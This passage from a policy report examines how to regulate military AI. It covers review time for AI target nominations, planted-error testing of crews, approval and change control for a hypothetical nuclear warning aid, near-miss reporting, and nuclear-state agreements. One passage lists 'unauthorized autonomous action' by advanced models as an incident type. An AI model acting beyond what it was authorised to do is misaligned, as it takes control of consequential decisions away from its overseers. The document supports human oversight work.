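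Yet an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, caused a far deadlier accident in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

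The accidents are too few, and their circumstances too different, to support a ranking of the two services. The Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew misread correct information from theirs. Training that only taught operators to be more sceptical would have helped in Iraq but not aboard the Vincennes.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on how the military buys software. Ding attributes Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture would not have prevented it. This explanation is compatible with Hawley's, since crews had to cope with a design that suited another mission. It gives a regulator reason to have operators try a tool while its developers can still change it, because a training course written later may teach people to work around a flaw.

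### What time pressure does to the warning aid

The event tree's miss rate of 1 in 10 for the duty crew depends on how long the crew has for its review. In the illustrative timetable, the radar check leaves the crew three of the five minutes. If a missile launched from a nearby submarine cut the deadline to three minutes, the crew would have one minute.

If this raised the crew's miss rate to 1 in 2, with no change to the aid's software or the number of safeguards, the yearly risk would be 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. That is five times the original estimate and 100 times the goal. The shared data fault, which raises the radar check's miss rate to about 6 per cent, would increase the risk to about 6 in 100,000 a year.

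These illustrative figures are for a crew that is always rushed. If only half of the false labels arrived under time pressure, the crew would miss 3 in 10 on average, and the base risk would be 6 in 1,000,000. A fivefold increase in the miss rate may also be pessimistic. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, giving participants less time while also hiding more features increased switching by only about 3 percentage points. But losing a few seconds in an online survey is very different from losing a few minutes before a possible nuclear attack, so a force would have to measure the effect with its own crews.

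### How many targets a person can review

In conventional targeting, the total workload may be a bigger problem than any single deadline. Suppose 20 people, about the number that one Army corps used with Maven, review the target-nomination tool's proposals for eight hours without a break. Together they have 9,600 minutes. The average time per proposal doesn't show how quickly hard cases use up those minutes, so the last column of this illustrative table assumes that 1 proposal in 10 needs half an hour.

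| Proposals in eight hours | Average time for each | Time left for each routine proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| 3,000 | 3.2 minutes | 13 seconds |

At 3,000 proposals, reviewers must either rush the hard cases or approve the routine ones with little scrutiny. Suppose 1 per cent of proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have 1,000 proposals to review but only 50 per cent when they have 3,000. They would approve two wrong targets in the first case and 15 in the second. Tripling the tool's output would increase the number of wrong targets approved more than sevenfold, even though the tool's accuracy hadn't changed.

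A regulator could set a minimum average review time and require the tool to hold back proposals when the queue is full. At ten minutes per proposal, 20 reviewers could handle 960 in eight hours. A force that wanted to review 3,000 in that time would need 63 reviewers, which would reduce the staff savings that made the tool attractive. Commanders might reasonably object that delay lets real targets escape. They could have urgent targets reviewed first, but they should not treat a 13-second approval as a check.

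A minimum time would not be enough, because a reviewer can wait it out without looking at anything. The force should also record whether reviewers opened a source other than the AI's summary, and how often they refused a proposal. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody feels able to refuse. Inspectors could find out which by giving reviewers some proposals that are known to be wrong.

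### The strike on the school in Minab

During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Critics have asked whether AI contributed, because US forces used Maven in the same war.

The strike, its location and the wider use of Maven do not prove the allegation that AI selected the school, and the Pentagon denies that its AI selects targets autonomously. Evidence that the target had passed through Maven would not show whether AI selected it, because the software might have misidentified the building or displayed an outdated record that a person had entered. To assess the human check, investigators would also need to know how long the reviewers had and whether they could see anything that showed the building was a school.

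A September 2026 congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), examined the human rights implications of military AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The workload figures support that general concern, but the concern is not evidence of what happened in Minab.

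Some targeting experts think more automation could prevent mistakes. NDTV's report gives the example of software that checks a proposed target against public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. This check would be useful whatever caused the Minab strike, provided the maps are not based on the same records as the proposed target.

### Whether a human check is enough

Some advocates want human control regardless of how well it works. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. On this view, a person should decide whether to kill and answer for the decision, however accurate the software becomes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also said that humans should make the final decision to use force, but he objects to fully autonomous weapons partly because the technology is not yet reliable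 enough, an objection that could weaken as the technology improves.

The moral argument is a good reason to require a person, but requiring one does not ensure that the person can do the job. The officer in the F-18 case was answerable for an engagement he had not meant to start. A force that gives reviewers 13 seconds each can blame them for a mistake, but it has not given them a fair chance to prevent it.

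Critics argue that keeping a human in the loop creates an illusion of safety. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares the role to that of operators of a medical treatment machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages. The operators learned to press P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI is useful because it reduces mental effort, but that this also encourages people to hand over their judgement.

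This is a strong argument against counting a person's approval as a protection without evidence, but not against involving a person. In 1983, Petrov stopped a false alarm that no other safeguard had caught. The Arms Control Association proposes keeping early-warning systems separate from those that authorise nuclear use and having a person carry information between them, so that a false warning couldn't pass automatically into the launch system. But the person would add a real check only if they could question the warning and compare it with another source.

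### Testing people with planted errors

A force can measure how well its human check works by planting errors in exercises and counting how many of them people catch. The test should also include correct outputs, because a crew could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting every output. For the warning aid, testers would mix false attack labels with simulated attacks, some of which the aid had missed. The missed attacks would provide the evidence on errors of omission that the aircraft experiments lack.

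To show with 95 per cent confidence that the duty crew accepts no more than 1 in 10 false warnings, testers would need to plant about 30 errors and see the crew catch them all. Showing the same under a one-minute deadline would take another 30. Showing that the radar cross-check meets its limit of 1 in 100 would take about 300. These are large numbers of exercises, but they are far more practical than the 60,000 events needed to test the aid's false-attack rate.

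The senior conference is harder to test. If senior commanders took part in ten exercises and rejected every false warning, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of 26 per cent. Using that figure instead of the illustrative 1 in 100 would give a yearly risk of about 5 in 100,000, 26 times the original estimate. The regulator should give the conference little credit until there is better evidence.

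Testers should vary the quality of the AI as well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI. The method's developers, who have used it in healthcare, found that experts often struggle to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes. A military version could show whether, when the warning aid is wrong, its crew does worse than it would without the aid.

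Testers would have to keep planted errors out of live warning systems, because simulated attack data in one caused the false alarm of November 1979. When testing target nominations, they should likewise use a copy of the system that is not connected to weapons, in case a reviewer approves a planted target.

Exercises will still overstate how well the crew would perform in service. The warning aid produces one false label in five years, so a crew given thirty planted ones in a single year, 150 times the service rate, would expect them. Testers could spread the errors over ordinary training shifts without announcing them, but they could not recreate the surprise of the first false label in five years. A regulator should therefore treat a good score as the best the crew is likely to do in service.

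A poor score can show how much time a crew needs for review. If a crew catches nine in ten false warnings when it has three minutes, but only five in ten when it has one minute, the regulator can make three minutes for review a condition of using the aid. When the force could not provide that time, it would have to switch off the aid's labels and have the crew work from the original sensor data.

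## Approving the system, controlling changes and reporting failures

A rule that the duty crew must have three minutes for its review protects people only if someone has the power to keep the warning aid out of service when the crew has less time. Whoever holds that power needs technical staff who can judge the evidence and a career that does not depend on the programme's success. They must also be told about later changes and failures, because an approval covers only the system they examined.

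### Who can refuse

The NRC nearly meets these conditions. It neither builds nor runs reactors, and no company may operate a civil reactor in the United States without its licence. But its independence has political limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners.

A military force would find an outside regulator harder to accept, since the reviewers would need access to some of its most sensitive secrets. Britain deals with this by placing the regulator inside the Ministry of Defence but outside the programmes it inspects. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator can refuse permission for work on naval reactors and warheads. It belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, a separate body that the ministry formed in 2015.

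Britain learned the value of this separation from an accident. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. The ministry set up a separate aviation regulator the following year.

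The US Air Force and Navy use safety study groups for their nuclear weapon systems. A group examines a system before it enters service and at intervals afterwards, and some of its members come from outside that military branch. It recommends safety rules, but more senior officials decide whether to adopt them.

Lawyers separately review whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since the 1970s. A reviewer might ask whether crews can aim a weapon at a particular military target. A weapon can be lawful and still be unreliable. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only proposes targets counts as a means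 or method of warfare.

| Reviewer | Position | Decision | Does the warning aid fall within its remit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Outside the companies it regulates | Whether a civil reactor may operate | No |
| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | Inside the ministry, outside the programmes | Whether work on naval reactors and warheads may go ahead | Only if the ministry extended its remit |
| US safety study group | Inside the service, with some outside members | Which safety rules to recommend for a nuclear weapon system | Only if the aid counts as part of the weapon system |
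| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Top of the Pentagon | Whether an autonomous weapon may enter development and service | No |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether a weapon is lawful | Probably not |

None of the American reviewers in the table clearly has the job of refusing the warning aid. The classified directive on nuclear command and control may assign that job to someone else.

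### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which describes the previous version, points out that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Developers must instead pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption.

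Under the 2023 version, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks.

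Most decision-support systems fall outside the directive because they are not weapons. The target-nomination tool proposes a target, an officer approves it, and a separate weapon carries out the strike, so the tool is not covered even if the officer has 13 seconds for each proposal. The directive therefore requires the senior review for a missile that chooses its own target but not for software that chooses targets for a thousand ordinary missiles.

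Other military AI depends on weaker guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. Officials on four projects told GAO that their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in service.

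Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to show how common these problems are. The staffing figures are more worrying. The division that teaches the department about the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. A team that small could not examine evidence on hundreds of systems, even if it had the power to refuse them.

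### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) sets the current policy for AI in national security. It directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for using them lawfully. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which a warning centre needs in a crisis. But the memorandum sets no measurable limits and creates no body that can refuse a system.

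Accountability in the chain of command gives a commander a reason to be careful and identifies who must answer for a failure, but it is no substitute for approval by someone else. An accountable commander still lacks an independent estimate of the warning aid's error rate, and blaming the commander after an accidental launch would be of little use.

The memorandum replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The framework published with Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That wording could have covered the warning aid, which informs such a decision. The 2026 memorandum does not repeat the rule, but it orders a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and either could contain a similar rule.

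It also gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, for updating the directive's definitions because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether a new version would cover decision support.

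The memorandum's firmest safety rule is that agencies must ensure no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a vendor from replacing the warning aid's network with one that nobody at the warning centre had tested. It would also prevent a vendor from switching off a version in which it had just found a dangerous fault. The vendor should therefore have to report such faults at once, and an official at the warning centre should have the authority to act on the report within minutes.

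### What Congress has proposed

Both chambers considered the gap as part of the annual defence policy bill for 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the directive's review process into law. Covered systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The committee would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban would not affect the warning aid, and the committee did not adopt a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

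These duties may be weaker than they look. A similar bill in the U.S. Congress requires a means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design". A developer could design a weapon that nobody can recall and then argue that a means of intervention would not be appropriate for that design.

The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. This is sensible because the office does not run the programmes it tests. But Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

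The bill may also give some testing authority to a new command for drones and other robots, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced such a command in September to get autonomous systems into use quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities to it if Congress does not act. The command will need to run its own trials to learn how to use its equipment, but it should not make the final decision on whether that equipment is safe.

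The House version would do more about decision support. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend the Pentagon's policies to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions on the use of force. It calls for risk-informed requirements for approval, testing and human involvement, and for systems to be revalidated quickly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the wider scope a "big change". He said that traditional planning involves many specialists who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

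The House wording clearly covers the target-nomination tool. It probably covers the warning aid too, since a report of attack influences the decision to retaliate, although the bill's examples are about planning and targeting. "Materially influence" needs a definition, which could come from the influence rating used to classify functions.

Neither version was law by mid-November 2026. The House and Senate still had to negotiate a joint text in a short session after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Liang finds the House bill less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon.

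### Whether a supplier may set limits

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year.

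The Pentagon has a good argument that a company should not decide how a country fights. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a supplier that could change its terms during a war would have power over military operations. A supplier's limits would also be an unreliable public safeguard, because another supplier might not impose them.

"Lawful" is a much weaker standard than "safe enough". No law forbids a military force from using an unreliable planning tool in an office, and a strike's being lawful does not show that the software behind it works. The developer may also know more than anyone else about where a model fails. Aircraft manufacturers use such knowledge to propose limits on speed and weight, which bind the operator once the regulator approves them.

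Military AI could use the same arrangement. A vendor would state which uses its evidence supported, and an approval authority that wanted to approve other uses would have to explain in writing what other evidence it relied on. The vendor could not veto a use on technical grounds, but the military could not ignore its warning. This would not settle a moral objection to a use that works well. Elected officials should decide what the armed forces may do, and a company should remain free to refuse to sell to them on those terms.

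### How delegated approval failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

No regulator has enough staff to check everything, so some delegation is unavoidable. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. That aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS relied on only one such sensor, although the aircraft had two.

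In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing increased this to 2.5 degrees. An international review for the FAA found in 2019 that the agency's staff had not been fully aware of how the software had changed. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

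A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described pressure on the people with delegated authority. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress later barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would respond.

An even smaller change could make the warning aid more dangerous. In the illustrative settings, lowering the score needed for an attack label from 0.95 to 0.50 produces a hundred times as many false labels without altering the network. A regulator could let the developer's staff measure response times, because others can easily repeat those measurements. The regulator itself should test the assumptions about the crew and keep control of anything that changes the aid's influence or the time for correction.

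### The cost of saying no

Regulators can also be too slow. A review of British nuclear regulation for the government, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It attributed this to overlapping regulators and a culture that put process ahead of results. The review covered defence as well as civil projects, so its criticism applies to military regulators too.

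Delay in approval matters more when an enemy is adapting. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a department memo intended to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. The memo requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, reuse relevant test data, and give written reasons for a refusal. If they do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days.

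Much of this is reasonable for drone defences, where waiting can leave a base exposed and crews can test a jammer many times. Requiring written reasons is a good idea, provided officials must give them for approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals require an explanation, a busy official will find it easier to approve. The effect of a regulator missing a deadline should also depend on the system's function. The logistics planner could go into service provisionally, while the warning aid would have to wait.

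Early discussion can shorten reviews without weakening them. In 2022 and 2023, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency ran a pilot "sandbox", in which regulators and developers worked through two possible uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. One use was judging the condition of a plant's structures, and the other involved a robot that handles material in a sealed glovebox. They could discuss what evidence a safety case would need without putting a real plant at risk.

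In a sandbox for the warning aid, reviewers could discover that the developer had no plan to test for missed attacks while this is still cheaper to fix, before anyone has built the system. But reviewers who have helped shape a design may be reluctant to reject it, so the military regulator should give the final decision to people who did not take part in the sandbox.

### When a change needs a new approval

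Reactor operators often change pumps, valves and procedures, and the NRC could not review every change in advance. Its rule 10 CFR 50.59 specifies which changes need prior approval. The operator compares the proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the design and the accidents it can withstand. If the change meets any of eight criteria, the operator must get the NRC's approval before making it. The table groups the criteria into five questions and adapts each one to the warning aid.

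| Question for a reactor | Question for the warning aid |
|---|---|
| Would the change make a known accident or an equipment malfunction more than minimally more likely? | Would it increase false labels or missed attacks, overall or for any type of event? |
| Would it make the consequences more than minimally worse? | Would an error reach more people or leave less time for correction? |
| Could it create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result? | Could the aid fail in a way that the event tree omits? |
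| Would it exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | Would it weaken a separate protection, such as the older display? |
| Does it depart from the method of analysis that showed the plant was safe? | Does the developer want to test it by a different method? |

An operator must also get approval to change the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the plant's licence. For other changes, the operator keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can then check whether the operator answered the questions honestly.

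The rule carries over well because it focuses the regulator on changes that affect safety. It is also more precise than the counter-drone memo, under which the services repeat a weapons safety review only if a "material change" creates a new risk. The memo's summary gives no guidance on how to recognise such a change.

The reactor rule is hard to apply to retraining. An engineer who replaces a pump can usually predict how the new one will differ, but nobody can predict from a list of new training examples which events the network will label differently. The answer to the question about new ways to fail is therefore nearly always "possibly", so almost every retrained version of the warning aid would need prior approval.

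Small increases could also add up. Industry guidance for the reactor rule treats a rise of up to 10 per cent in an accident's frequency as minimal. If the developer updated the aid every month and each version gave 10 per cent more false labels than the last, the rate of false labels would more than triple in a year (1.1^12 is about 3.1). The regulator should therefore compare each version with the one it originally approved.

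The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer of medical AI submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, the tests for each change and the possible harm. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This approach would suit the logistics planner. For the warning aid, the regulator could agree on the tests in advance but should still approve each release, because the force can usually keep the old version running while it waits.

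### Which of the 60,000 trials still count

Suppose the warning aid has passed its test by labelling none of 60,000 harmless events as an attack, and the developer then proposes a change. The new version needs its own evidence, but the testers may be able to reuse the events.

| Change | Prior approval? | What remains of the 60,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the network on new recordings from the same sensors | Yes | No results carry over, but testers can run the new version on the same events if none was in its training data |
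| The network receives data from a new satellite | Yes | No results carry over, and the old recordings lack the new satellite's data |
| The vendor updates the display software and leaves the network unchanged | Not if a rerun gives identical labels and scores and the display tests still pass | All results carry over |
| The vendor replaces the model without explaining what changed | Yes | No results carry over, and testers cannot rule out that the new model trained on the test events |

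The new satellite is the hardest case. Collecting 60,000 real events with its data would again take 300 years, so the developer would have to rely heavily on simulation. Meanwhile, the force could show the satellite's data on a separate screen without feeding it to the network. This would give the officer extra information without invalidating the old trials. If the satellite used the same communications line as the older display, the engineers would also need to repeat their search for shared causes of failure.

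Reusing test events makes retraining much cheaper, but it gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version with an error rate exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of completing 60,000 trials without an error. If the developer submitted 12 such versions in a year and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent. The outside testers should therefore add new events regularly, record every attempt, and demand more evidence after a failure.

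Testers also have to decide whether to repeat the trials with people after the network is retrained. Records of how often the older display loses power would still be valid, but the duty crew's results might not be, because the new network's mistakes could be more convincing. Testers could first show the crew a small sample of the new false labels, then repeat all 30 planted errors if the crew caught a smaller share than before.

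### Operating limits and urgent fixes

Software can also become unsafe without being changed. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was supposed to protect the area but did not fire, and GAO's 1992 investigation traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second but could not store one-tenth exactly in binary. Each count was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, or about 3.6 million counts, so the total error was about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place for the missile.

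The Army's engineers had designed Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that accuracy had fallen noticeably after eight hours. The Army then warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system would have taken about a minute and reset its clock. With an eight-hour operating limit, crews would have known when to restart.

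The regulator should write the warning aid's operating limits as numbers that the crew can check. These could include the maximum hours since the last restart, the number of events the aid can handle at once, and the three-minute minimum for the crew's review. The aid should display a warning when it approaches a limit, so that the crew does not have to remember them all during a crisis.

Dhahran is also a reason to update software quickly, because people can die when approval is slow. The Army had finished a software fix on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

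The Pentagon's newest software rules are meant to speed up development while keeping some control over it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction encourages programmers to use AI, but a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that officials must be able to audit the approved AI services.

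Those records would help an investigator find out which network was running when the warning aid failed. The instruction also requires each part of the department to monitor its AI in service against performance benchmarks. However, the same organisations decide what risks each use carries and whether its performance is good enough. This leaves the warning aid without an outside reviewer, though the arrangement may work for ordinary software. The January order to deliver new commercial models within 30 days of release adds pressure to approve a new version before anyone has finished testing the previous one.

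The regulator could have a short emergency procedure for urgent fixes. Suppose a routine update to the aid's software introduced a clock error like Patriot's. The crew would first impose a limit, such as a restart every eight hours, or go back to the previous version. The developer would then fix only the clock, and testers would rerun the stored events before the new version went live. The developer could not add a retrained network to the same update, because the urgency of the clock fix would not justify skipping the network's tests.

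### Reporting failures and near misses

Airlines learned to share reports of near misses after an accident that such a report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

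The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of crime or accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

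Reports of near misses would be even more valuable for the warning aid. In the illustrative event tree, a false label gets past the duty crew only once in 5,000 years, so a reporting system limited to false warnings sent to senior commanders would almost certainly stay empty. The system should record every false attack label and the high-scoring harmless events that the regulator counts as early signs of trouble. Each report should include the software version, the sensor data, the score and how long each check took.

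Crews need protection if they are to report honestly. An officer who rightly rejects a false label may have broken a procedure in doing so. Stanislav Petrov's superiors reprimanded him after the 1983 false alarm for failing to fill in the operations log. If a force treats officers this way, its crews will report less about the next false alarm. Protection should not cover sabotage or deliberate falsification.

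Both defence bills would create a reporting system for military AI. The Senate committee's version would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version would also track weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident. Another proposal in the U.S. Congress lists incidents involving the most advanced AI models, including "unauthorized autonomous action". Such incidents are relevant because a vendor may see a fault in civilian use before the same model fails in a military system.

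### Learning from failures under secrecy

A public database of everything that fools the warning aid would show adversaries how to attack it. Even inside the armed forces, a detailed report should go only to people who need it. But if each report stayed at the warning centre that wrote it, other centres could repeat the mistake, as TWA did.

The force could solve part of this problem by writing each report at three levels of detail. Cleared investigators would receive the full sensor data. Other users of the same software would receive a warning and an instruction, such as "do not rely on labels for events near the horizon at sunrise", without the data behind it. Legislators and the public would receive yearly totals. Hart and Goldwater's Senate report is a precedent for publishing totals, since it disclosed the number of American missile-warning conferences during the Cold War.

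The body that holds failure reports should be separate from the commanders who decide promotions and from the office that buys the software. American military aviation already separates safety investigations, in which witnesses can speak confidentially, from inquiries that may lead to punishment. A small team with security clearances could investigate failures in command systems on the same terms. It would also need the right to inspect system logs directly, because crews cannot report events they did not notice.

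Failure reports should be able to trigger a review of the original approval. If the warning aid met its limit of 5 false labels per 100,000 harmless events, and there were 200 such events a year, the chance of a false label in its first year would be about 1 per cent. The regulator could therefore decide in advance that a single false label in that year would suspend the approval. The crew would then work from the original sensor data until investigators had found the cause and the regulator had approved the aid again.

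## Agreeing on limits between rival states

Suspending the warning aid after a false label protects a country only from its own mistakes. A rival with a worse warning system and no regulator could still start a nuclear war by accident.

### Why each state depends on the others

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch to Russia weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not received the notice, so a better American or Norwegian warning system would not have prevented the false alarm.

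Suppose eight of the nine nuclear-armed states each have a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, and the ninth has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The combined risk is about 1 in 9,900 a year. If the eight safer states eliminated their own risk, the total would fall by less than 1 per cent. Halving the ninth state's risk would nearly halve the total, so the other eight have a selfish reason to help it do so.

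Each state also fears that caution will slow it down. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance". Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) finds that the directives of June 2026 were more careful. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind could push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, or to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land.

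This fear makes more sense in conventional war, where the side that picks targets faster can strike first. A rival's faster software does not make its missiles arrive sooner, so it does not by itself give a warning crew less time. But the Arms Control Association points out that swarms of reconnaissance drones, with AI to analyse their data, could find mobile nuclear missile launchers that now survive by hiding. The state that owns the launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning. It would then depend more on its warning system, so an agreement that covered only warning software would leave out one of the main reasons to decide quickly.

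### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

The 2022 promise by France, Britain and the United States covers actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision, while the US–China statement of November 2024 covers only the decision itself. The warning aid informs a decision but does not make one, so only the 2022 promise covers it. Under the 2024 wording, a state could fully automate its warning system as long as a person gave the final order.

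Russia has joined neither statement. Under its nuclear doctrine, the president decides on nuclear use, but the doctrine does not limit what information he may receive from software. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. In most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision, but Russia has not published how the system works.

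India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan was an early supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons, which is a separate issue from control over nuclear launches. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make promises about how it controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

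### Votes, summits and treaty talks in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that states keep human control and oversight over their nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The original sponsors, listed in the UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons.

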